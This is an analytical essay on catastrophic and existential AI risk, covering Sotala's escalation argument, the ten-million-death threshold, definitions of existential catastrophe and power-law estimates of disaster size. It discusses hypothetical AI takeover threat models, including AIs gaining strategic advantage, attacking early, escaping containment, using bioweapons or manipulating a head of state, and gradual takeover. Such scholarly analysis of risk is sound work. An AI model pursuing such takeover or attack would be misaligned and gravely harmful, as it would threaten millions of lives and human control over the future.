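# Catastrophic and existential AI harm: the ten-million-death threshold and escalation through global turbulence

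## The claim that an AI catastrophe could become an existential one

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. A global catastrophe seriously damages human well-being worldwide. Humanity could recover from many such events, as it has from pandemics and world wars. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and existential risk is the risk of such an outcome. Philosophers still argue over exactly where the boundary lies, and Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

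Ten million deaths is a severity threshold, an amount of harm, in deaths or money, above which an event falls into a named category. For disasters that kill people indirectly, the usual measure of the death toll is excess deaths, the number of deaths in a period minus the number that would have occurred without the event.

In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala combined the ten-million-death threshold with a claim about escalation, in which a catastrophe humanity could recover from leads to one it could not. Sotala argued that an AI disaster that kills millions could cause global turbulence, in which institutions come under strain, agreements weaken, and coordination and long-term planning become harder. A later AI project could then go wrong in a way that humanity never recovers from.

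### Why world domination was too narrow a test

Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe described the same scenario, which *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) sets out in five steps. First, humans build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Second, the seed AI sets off a series of increasingly intelligent AIs. Third, the series ends in one or more superintelligences, AIs significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Fourth, the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that means enough technological and other superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Fifth, it uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe.

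Barrett and Baum modeled one path to AI catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram nuclear engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one. In their tree, the catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, somebody must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

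Sotala's chapter, published in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, responds to critics who would reject one premise and then treat the whole case for AI risk as refuted. Sotala collected many separate routes to disaster so that the case no longer depended on any single one, which is what "disjunctive" means in the title. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the arithmetic. A disaster that requires several conditions together is at most as probable as the least probable of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would be enough to cause is at least as probable as the most probable of them.

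Sotala wanted to do without the premise of world domination, among others, because a catastrophe does not require it. Suppose an AI launches an attack designed to destroy human civilization, and the attack kills much of humanity and destroys the AI as well. Nobody rules the world afterwards, so by Bostrom's definition the AI never had a decisive strategic advantage, but the attack was clearly a catastrophe.

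Sotala therefore defined a lower level of power, a major strategic advantage, as enough technological and other superiority "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that could dominate the world would also have this advantage, but an AI might have it and still be far from able to dominate the world. The forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination might require an AI to be unassailable by existing or future attacks, while destruction does not require this.

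Sotala sees two problems with ignoring the distinction and preparing only for an AI capable of taking over the world, but accepts that this approach is reasonable in many ways, since anyone who can handle such an AI can presumably handle a weaker one. First, if world domination turned out to be extremely improbable, a large part of AI safety research would wrongly look irrelevant. Second, some defences might deny an AI a decisive advantage but still let it gain a major one. As a hypothetical example, armed forces that no AI could infiltrate might rule out world domination but do nothing to stop a pathogen. The second problem seems more serious because it concerns what would actually protect people, and not only how the research looks to outsiders.

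### How capable the AI would have to be

An AI does not need to be generally superior to humans to gain a major strategic advantage. Sotala's 2018 blog summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, names three "crucial capabilities" that might be enough: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How capable an AI would need to be in any of these areas depends on the defences it faces. An AI skilled enough at making pathogens to overwhelm a world with poor vaccines might achieve little in a better-prepared one.

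Sotala's best evidence here is the weapons that people of ordinary intelligence have already built. The United States and Russia have nuclear weapons that could probably kill most of humanity, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce some 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala attributes the absence of a catastrophe so far to the values of those in charge rather than a lack of means. Because such weapons already exist, an AI capable of social manipulation might not need its own if it could win over a single head of state.

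The evidence on cyberwarfare is much thinner. Sotala cites the WannaCry worm, which infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries in May 2017 and disrupted health care, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid that cut off about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people. Both were serious, but by Sotala's own account no cyberattack had yet directly caused even one death, let alone ten million. The claim that an AI could cross the threshold without dominating the world rests mainly on the biological and nuclear cases.

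Sotala divides the usual argument for AI risk into a capability claim, that an AI could become able to do serious harm, and a value claim, that it might act on values at odds with humanity's. The chapter also deals almost entirely with the capability claim. It discusses motives only where they affect when an AI would find it worthwhile to attack, and it sets aside harm that a cooperative AI might do by accident. Showing that an AI could kill ten million people therefore doesn't establish that one would.

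### How the figure of ten million entered AI writing

Barrett and Baum deliberately left "major global catastrophe" undefined, calling it "a thorny moral issue". In extending their model, Sotala set the threshold at ten million deaths. The same figure appears in Sotala's earlier work with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, define a catastrophic risk as something that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale "and cause ten million or more fatalities". The paper surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute first published the survey in 2013, and it later appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta*. Sotala and Yampolskiy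 repeated the definition in a 2017 book chapter. They credit it to the introduction that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote for their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Changing the threshold from ten million deaths to one million or a hundred million would not alter the recommendations in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. The figure appears in a footnote, the abstract mentions only serious damage on a global scale, and the survey does not sort proposals by how many deaths each might prevent.

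In the 2018 chapter, the definition of a major strategic advantage depends on the ten-million-death threshold, so a lower threshold would let weaker AI systems qualify. But Sotala uses the number loosely. The chapter's conclusion describes a major strategic advantage as the power to cause at least tens of millions of casualties, and the blog summary gives "hundreds of millions of deaths" as an example of a disaster that is catastrophic but not existential. Ten million looks like a marker for a very large disaster, and Sotala does not argue for it over similar figures.

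The same footnote in the 2015 survey defines existential risk more narrowly than is now common, covering only threats of human extinction. That definition excludes an escalation that ends with an AI in permanent control of the world and humans alive but with no say in their future, though this outcome could well count as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The four steps of the escalation argument

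Merely catastrophic risks, Sotala writes, "could also turn into existential ones, if they contribute to global turbulence". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI without the power to dominate the world causes a global catastrophe.
2. The destruction produces global turbulence.
3. Turbulence makes a later AI project more likely to fail, and to fail worse.
4. That later failure is an existential catastrophe.

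Turbulence is milder than civilizational collapse, which is the breakdown of large-scale government, trade and industry across most of the world. In a turbulent world, governments still function and laboratories still build AI. Step 3 requires this, because without a working AI industry there would be no later project to fail. If the argument is right, turbulence is a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. Sotala took the idea from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016). Their paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, traced turbulence to the speed and scale of AI-driven change, and Sotala added that mass destruction would also cause it.

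The argument is short for such a large claim. Sotala gives it three sentences near the start of the chapter and returns to it briefly in the conclusion. None of the chapter's four example scenarios covers the whole argument. The closest is "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build AI systems that are not yet very capable, and each system attacks early because a stronger rival might act first. The systems do "catastrophic damage before being contained". The scenario ends there, after step 1, and does not describe the aftermath.

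The two statements of the argument also end differently. Near the start of the chapter, the later AI project fails more catastrophically and does more damage. In the conclusion, Sotala says the chaos could lead to the emergence of an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, even if humans had shut down the AI that caused the chaos. This second version explains much better why the outcome might be permanent, since a hostile AI that rules the world could prevent any recovery. But it relies on the premise that an AI could dominate the world, which Sotala had set out to do without. Someone who rejects that premise can accept that an AI might kill ten million people and still reject this route to an existential catastrophe. The first version avoids the problem, but then step 4 needs some other reason why the damage would last.

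The argument is also in some tension with the chapter's title, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". Sotala offers many alternative routes to step 1, and each makes a first catastrophe more likely. But escalation from there requires every later step to happen. Additional ways for an AI to kill ten million people don't make the resulting turbulence more likely to lead to a worse failure later on.

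Sotala puts no probabilities on any of the steps, which is normal for the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still mainly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. It contrasts this with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Barrett and Baum used diagrams from that tradition but left out the numbers because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

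It is still possible to say which numbers would matter. Let C be an AI catastrophe that humanity survives, and X a later existential catastrophe caused by AI. The existential risk that C adds is

P(C) × [P(X given C) − P(X given no C)].

Escalation accounts only for the existential risk that an earlier AI catastrophe adds, since a later AI project might end in disaster even if no earlier one had killed millions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a survivable AI catastrophe is 20%, and that it would raise the chance of a later existential one from 10% to 15%. Escalation then adds one percentage point to the overall existential risk, although the total risk is 15% if the first catastrophe happens.

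The difference in the formula need not be positive. After an AI killed ten million people, governments might restrict AI development so severely that X became less likely than before, in which case the catastrophe would have lowered existential risk. Steps 2 and 3 assume that the damage to institutions would raise the risk more than the governments' response would lower it.

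## What makes a catastrophe existential

All the main definitions of existential catastrophe include the early extinction of humanity. Most also include some disasters that leave people alive, but they differ over which ones. This matters for the escalation argument because, under some definitions, an AI disaster that killed ten million people and left humanity in great danger could already be existential, before any later AI project failed.

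### The main definitions

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for dangers that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) revised the definition to cover two kinds of threat: the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth, and a severe and lasting loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy, and extinction after a long and successful history would not be a catastrophe. Because it also includes "desirable", applying it sometimes requires a judgement about which futures are good.

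Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four kinds by how they affect technological maturity, which is roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it. It might also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards.

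In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) had described the harm to survivors as humanity's quality of life being lowered "permanently and drastically", rather than as lost potential. They compared life after the catastrophe with what it could have been, not with life today, so people might live in reasonable comfort and still be the survivors of an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or a terrible social order that people can never escape. Ord leaves the threshold vague but adds, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, that afterwards "very little remains". Losing a third of humanity's potential would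 be dreadful but not existential by this standard.

Potential is hard to measure, and *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) replaced it with expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. The paper defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed all these definitions and prefers a similar one, "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

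### Permanence and the number of dead

None of these definitions includes a number of deaths. Bostrom and Ćirković list past disasters that killed more than ten million people, among them the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two world wars. All were global catastrophes, but humanity recovered from each. Bostrom points out that the wars and the flu are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century. Ord excludes even "new dark ages", because a dark age can end.

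Permanence matters because humanity can learn from a disaster it survives. After a pandemic, governments can stockpile vaccines and change how laboratories work. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to apply its lessons, so the only workable approach is to prevent the first one, as Bostrom and Ćirković argue.

A permanent loss must also be very large to count as existential. Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to show that a very large loss can be temporary. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could equal that from human extinction. Greaves suggests adding "permanent" to the definition to exclude such cases, since the disasters that worry people in practice would make the whole future worse. The permanence condition is therefore partly a choice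 about which disasters to focus on.

### Extinction, near-extinction and tyranny

If everyone died next year, the definitions would mostly agree, but the answer depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom and Greaves both use the word for intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the biological species, and Greaves adds that it must be sentient. Replacement by a worthy successor therefore need not be an existential catastrophe, and Greaves allows that the successor could be artificial. An AI that killed about eight billion people and then created vast numbers of happy minds might not have caused an existential catastrophe in this sense. People who find that conclusion intolerable have a reason to use the term "human extinction" instead.

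Suppose a disaster kills 99% of people and the rest rebuild. About eight billion people die, roughly eight hundred times the ten-million threshold. But if the survivors' descendants eventually have prospects as good as those before the disaster, it was not existential by Bostrom's definition or Ord's, because humanity's loss was not permanent. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts otherwise should explain what would prevent it.

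A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed hardly anyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. A definition that counts only extinction would make the volcano the existential catastrophe, which seems wrong because most of the damage happened when the regime took power. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the catastrophe is the takeover, provided the regime is bad enough that little of humanity's potential is left.

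A small chance of escape makes the tyranny harder to classify. In Greaves's version, people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the regime has not reduced it at all. And if people do escape, the loss was not "permanent", even though the takeover was exactly the kind of event that everyone should have tried to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value, and later losing the last hope of escape would be a second one. If the rebels win instead, their victory is an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value.

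### A disaster that only worsens the odds

Suppose instead that an AI disaster kills ten million people and the chance of later human extinction rises from 1% to 20%. This case matters most for the escalation argument. Greaves distinguishes between judging an event "ex post", by what finally happens, and judging it "ex ante", by the prospects it leaves behind. Whether this disaster counts as existential depends on which of the two we use.

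If we classify the disaster by its eventual outcome, its status is not settled on the day it strikes. It was only a global catastrophe if humanity survives, but an existential catastrophe all along if it leads to extinction, though nobody could have known that at the time. Out of a hundred such histories, twenty end in extinction, and one of those would have ended that way without the disaster, so the disaster is existential in about nineteen.

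Small actions change which people are born, so helping someone across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Under this approach, the help would then be an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds a little strange. One remedy is to count only consequences that someone could reasonably have predicted, which already moves towards judging by prospects.

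Judged by prospects, the disaster gets a verdict straight away. In Greaves's definition, an event is existential if

(expected value before − expected value after) > α × (expected value before − value if humanity went extinct at once).

Here α is whatever counts as "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival a value of 100, the expected value is 99 before the disaster and 80 after it, a loss of about 19%, which is well below both thresholds. The ten million deaths barely affect this result if the future is long. The disaster would have to raise the chance of extinction from 1% to more than 50.5% to cross the 50% threshold, and to more than 90.1% to cross the 90% threshold.

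A bad enough worsening of humanity's prospects is therefore an existential catastrophe whether or not a later disaster follows. A first AI disaster that raised the chance of extinction to 60% would be existential under the 50% threshold, even if humanity survived. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't say how large "a large fraction" is, so someone who thought 19% was large could call the milder case existential too. That would be hard to justify on Ord's reading, in which very little remains.

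Both approaches have drawbacks. If a disaster is judged by its final outcome, people can't tell while it is happening whether it is existential. Judging by prospects can count a near miss as an existential catastrophe. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a war had been certain to end humanity's future, the crisis would have come close to being an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold, even though it ended without a war.

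The choice between the two approaches matters less than it seems for decisions about what to prevent, because the disaster adds the same 19 percentage points to existential risk under either one. The approaches differ on whether the later failure, the fourth step of the escalation argument, has to happen before the result counts as existential.

In judging whether an event is an existential catastrophe, Greaves counts what the event would cause and ignores what it would merely be evidence of. She gives the example of a world dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. When the public learns this, the future looks far worse, but the damage was done at the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. This calculation is called counterfactual imaging. It is based on how the world would go if the event happened, while ordinary conditional probability describes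 what someone should believe on learning that it had.

An AI disaster that killed ten million people might weaken institutions and so create new danger. It would also show many people that AI had been more dangerous than they thought, which would raise their estimate of the risk without raising the risk itself. If their estimate jumped from 1% to 20%, much of the increase could come from this new evidence. Likewise, the gap between P(X given C) and P(X given no C) measures escalation only to the extent that the first catastrophe causes the gap.

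### How much worse an existential catastrophe would be

The best-known argument for treating existential catastrophes as a separate class comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survive, they may have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

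Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, there is room for at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, raising the chance of extinction by 19 points means 1.9 × 10^15 fewer expected lives, almost two hundred million times the ten million who died in the disaster.

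These figures depend on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be "depends very sensitively" on how much weight to give such people. Many philosophers argue that someone who never exists cannot lose anything. If only people already alive matter, going from 99% dead to 100% dead kills about 80 million more people, while going from peace to 99% dead kills about eight billion. Most people's answer to Parfit's question is then right. Greaves notes that people who think preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness may doubt that early extinction would be bad at all.

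Even so, escalation matters whether or not one accepts Parfit's conclusion. If extinction would come within the lifetimes of people now alive, a 19-point rise in its probability means about 1.5 billion expected deaths among them, around 150 times the toll of the first disaster. When the rise is small, how much escalation matters depends on whether future people count. Suppose a disaster that killed ten million people raised the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. That is about 800,000 expected deaths among the living, far fewer than the disaster itself caused, so someone who counts only existing people should worry mainly about the disaster. On Bostrom's estimate, the same rise is an expected loss of a trillion lives, so someone who counts those lives should worry almost entirely about escalation.

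Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also condemn existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People might also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are good reasons to care about human survival, but they don't imply that losing it would be two hundred million times worse than ten million deaths. Someone loyal to the human project might reject that figure and still consider the project's end far worse than those deaths.

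Permanent tyranny raises a somewhat different question from extinction, because the people it harms will actually exist. Greaves expects even people who doubt that extinction would be terrible to want a term that covers an AI-enabled totalitarian takeover. But they could not use Greaves's own definition, because it measures every loss against extinction, and if extinction is not very bad, losing half as much is not very bad either.

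People who care about the distant future also disagree about how much to focus on existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, object that this makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, people could do a great deal of good by improving the values and institutions that become permanent, without preventing any existential catastrophe. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that most such permanent arrangements would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If MacAskill and Assadi are right, whether a loss counts as existential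 has little moral importance, since a 19% loss of expected value is about a fifth as bad as extinction either way.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, object to the idea of potential itself. They argue that it builds one contested vision of a good future into what looks like the neutral study of danger. This vision, which they call techno-utopian, combines the beliefs that people should try to become posthuman, that the best world contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future outweigh almost everything else.

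Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as near-term extinction through nuclear war, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. They think few people would accept this, and cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, not all of whom want to maximize total well-being.

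Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He argues that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and then take its time, in a "Long Reflection", deciding what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. Some choices also can't wait, such as how fast to develop technology. A person who hopes to overcome human biology sees danger in slowing it down, while someone else sees danger in speeding it up. Cremer and Kemp add that abstract definitions can hide a researcher's values, whereas Bostrom's definition at least makes them explicit.

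Bostrom concedes part of this, calling the concept "in part an evaluative notion" and accepting that some of the judgements involved are controversial. But Bostrom argues that uncertainty about values is itself a reason to prevent existential catastrophe, because people who don't yet know what is worth wanting should preserve their ability to find out and to act on the answer. Cremer and Kemp respond that anyone who wants to keep options open still has to decide which options are worth keeping.

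The objection seems strongest against stagnation and weakest against extinction and brutal tyranny. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction and that almost nobody would want to live in some futures. They recommend studying the causes of global catastrophe and of human extinction separately from the question of which societies are best. That would change the escalation argument only modestly. Someone could ask whether an AI disaster makes human extinction more likely without mentioning potential, but they would miss the case of a permanent AI dictatorship that kept people alive.

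Cremer and Kemp also call the line between catastrophic and existential risks "hazy and arbitrary", because nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. They note that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead. Judging by prospects partly answers this criticism, since it requires only the best estimate the evidence supports, not a confident prediction. But nobody can currently measure finely enough to tell a rise to 20% from a rise to 60%, and that difference decides whether the first disaster was itself existential.

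## Why ten million deaths

Bostrom and Ćirković open *Global Catastrophic Risks* by saying that the term "lacks a sharp definition", and they use it loosely for any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They do not define a global catastrophe as an event that kills ten million people. Their candidates range from pandemics and volcanic eruptions to economic collapse and worldwide tyrannies. They answer the objection that such different dangers don't belong in one book by arguing that the dangers are linked. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and dust and disturb the climate. In many kinds of disaster, much of the damage also comes from what happens to social order afterwards, an idea close to global turbulence.

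### The 2008 definition

Bostrom and Ćirković add two reference points to their loose definition. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, is not a global catastrophe. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, is a global catastrophe even if some region of the world escapes it. Both pairs of figures work out to $1 million of damage per death. Bostrom and Ćirković leave the thousandfold range between the two points vague because a precise cut-off "does not appear needful at this stage".

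They give no reason for choosing ten million over five or twenty, but they hardly need one, since a reference point only has to be a case that nobody would dispute. A disaster that killed one million people might also be a global catastrophe under their definition.

They rely more on three variables to sort risks. Scope is how many people a disaster would affect: personal, local, global or trans-generational (including everyone who might live in the future). Intensity is how badly it would affect them: imperceptible, endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a thousandth of a degree of warming is global but imperceptible. Global catastrophic risks have at least global scope and at least endurable intensity, and existential risks are an especially severe subset. The third variable is probability, judged on current evidence,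 which affects how serious a risk is but not which category it belongs to.

This scheme has no death count. "Terminal" covers a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life as well as death, so a worldwide tyranny could rank among the worst disasters without killing anyone. The scheme can also conflict with the ten-million-death threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković's diagram places genocide at local scope, which would exclude it, yet their list of past disasters with more than ten million deaths includes the Nazi genocides. Apparently enough deaths can make a disaster global even if it happens far from much of the world.

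### How a clear case became a minimum

In this introduction, Bostrom and Ćirković say that ten million deaths are enough to make an event a global catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite it for a stricter definition than it contains, under which an event must cause at least ten million deaths to count, and Sotala kept that wording in 2018. A disaster that killed five million people might count under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but would not under the stricter one.

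The AI definition also omits the $10 trillion alternative. Suppose an AI system wrecked the world's financial markets and destroyed $20 trillion of wealth, but few people died. Bostrom and Ćirković would call this a global catastrophe, but it would not be one under the AI definition. Nor would a worldwide tyranny that kept nearly everyone alive, although worldwide tyranny is one of the examples on the first page of the 2008 introduction.

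As defined in 2008, every existential risk was also a global catastrophic risk. That no longer holds if a catastrophe requires ten million deaths and an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent AI dictatorship that killed no one would then be existential but not catastrophic. Sotala and Yampolskiy avoid this problem only because they count extinction alone as existential.

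The change was probably an accident, made when a page of discussion was summarized in one clause of a footnote. Some of Sotala's own examples don't fit the footnote well. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until the systems make all of them. Sotala lists this as a case of major strategic advantage, and the AIs might well be able to kill millions, but the scenario doesn't include any deaths.

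Some later AI writing is closer to the original. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities or severe disruption to the social and political global order" as examples of catastrophic harm. Like the original, this wording is vague and allows for a catastrophe without mass death, but it omits the dollar figure.

The stricter version has an advantage, because people can at least try to estimate a death toll, while they can argue endlessly about whether a disruption was severe. But the requirement seems too narrow for the escalation argument. The second step of that argument depends on damage to institutions and cooperation, and a financial collapse might do more of that damage than an epidemic with a higher death toll.

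### A number or a share of humanity

Ten million people are about 0.12% of the 8.3 billion alive today. Other researchers have set much higher thresholds, defined as a share of the population. In 2016, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the death of 10% of humanity, which would now be 830 million people. In 1999, Atkinson used 25%, now about 2.1 billion.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sets its threshold at about 10% of the global population, but it counts people affected instead of people killed. One of its historical examples, the 1918 flu, would not meet a 10% threshold for deaths. The flu killed 50 to 100 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, or about 3% to 6%.

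With a fixed number, every death counts equally, whenever it happens. A fixed number also requires no estimate of world population, which is an advantage for older disasters. Its drawback is that it becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. Ten million deaths were about 0.55% of humanity in 1918, more than four times today's share.

The share of people killed is more useful than the number for judging whether a society's institutions would survive a disaster. The Antonine plague, which struck the Roman Empire in the second century, killed about 7.5 million people, according to the central estimate used in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020). That is below ten million, but it was 3.7% of everyone alive, and the same share today would be about 283 million people.

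Measuring deaths as a share of world population can mislead when the question is how often disasters happen. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) argues for using absolute numbers. Dividing war deaths by world population assumes that each extra person adds equally to the violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has also grown so much over two centuries that dividing by it almost always makes war appear to decline. Clauset accepts that population has some effect on the size of wars, but not such a simple one.

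For the escalation argument, the share of people killed is a better guide to the damage than the number, but a global share is still crude because it ignores where they died. The Greek civil war of 1946 to 1949 killed 154,000 people in battle in a country of 7.4 million, about 2% of its population. This devastated Greece but was barely visible in the world total. Losing ten million people from the few countries that build advanced AI could affect later AI projects very differently from losing the same number spread evenly around the world.

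### How far beyond ten million a disaster might go

A threshold sets only a minimum death toll. How far an event might exceed it depends on the distribution of event sizes, which is extremely wide for wars and epidemics. Researchers often describe this distribution with a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability that an event kills at least N people is proportional to N^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the more common giant events are relative to merely large ones.

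Comparing two sizes makes the unknown constant cancel out. If an event has killed more than N1 people, the chance that it also kills more than N2 is

(N1/N2)^a.

If N1 is ten million and N2 is 830 million, a tenth of humanity, then N1/N2 is 1/83. This gives a chance of about 11% if a = 0.5 and 1.2% if a = 1. The result depends heavily on the exponent a, and the published estimates of a come from wars and epidemics.

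The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson first proposed a power law for wars in the 1940s. Clauset tested it on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that it fits the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The tail exponent is 0.53 ± 0.07. (Clauset's own figure is 1.53. Like many papers on war, his uses the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.) *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives similar values, between 0.54 and 0.64, for three databases of conflict deaths.

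Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. Their estimate corresponds to a = 0.62, and the chance of reaching 830 million deaths ranges from about 2% to 13% within one standard error of that estimate. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a power law to the same 72 epidemics with a lower starting size, about 33,000 deaths, and got an exponent of only 0.344.

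What counts as one event matters even more. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with the attacks and battles inside them. Tail exponents are about 0.5 to 0.7 for the sizes of whole wars, but cluster around 1.5 for the sizes of individual events within a war.

| What the exponent describes | Source | Tail exponent a | Chance that an event above 10 million deaths also exceeds 830 million |
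|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | Clauset | 0.53 | 10% |
| Conflicts in three databases | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.54–0.64 | 6–9% |
| Epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 7% |
| Epidemics, lower starting size | Corral | 0.344 | 22% |
| Single events within a war | *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* | about 1.5 | 0.1% |

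An AI disaster that killed more than ten million people would have roughly a one in ten chance of killing a tenth of humanity if it resembled a whole war, and nearer one in a thousand if it resembled a single attack.

These exponents also imply that disasters with ten million or more deaths vary widely in size. With Clauset's exponent, half of all events that pass ten million deaths also pass 37 million, and about 30% pass a hundred million. When a is 1 or less, a power law with no upper limit has no finite average.

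One explanation for such long tails is that violence grows by multiplication. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that the largest wars usually become so large through escalation, an increase in fighting within one war. These wars are not unusually long and don't usually begin with intense fighting. In each further year of a conflict, there is a risk of about 10% that the yearly death toll roughly doubles and a 1% risk that it rises tenfold or more.

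Nobody knows whether AI disasters would grow in this way. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk" and the common speculation that AI capabilities and risks might jump past some threshold. Any exponent used for AI disasters is therefore borrowed from other phenomena.

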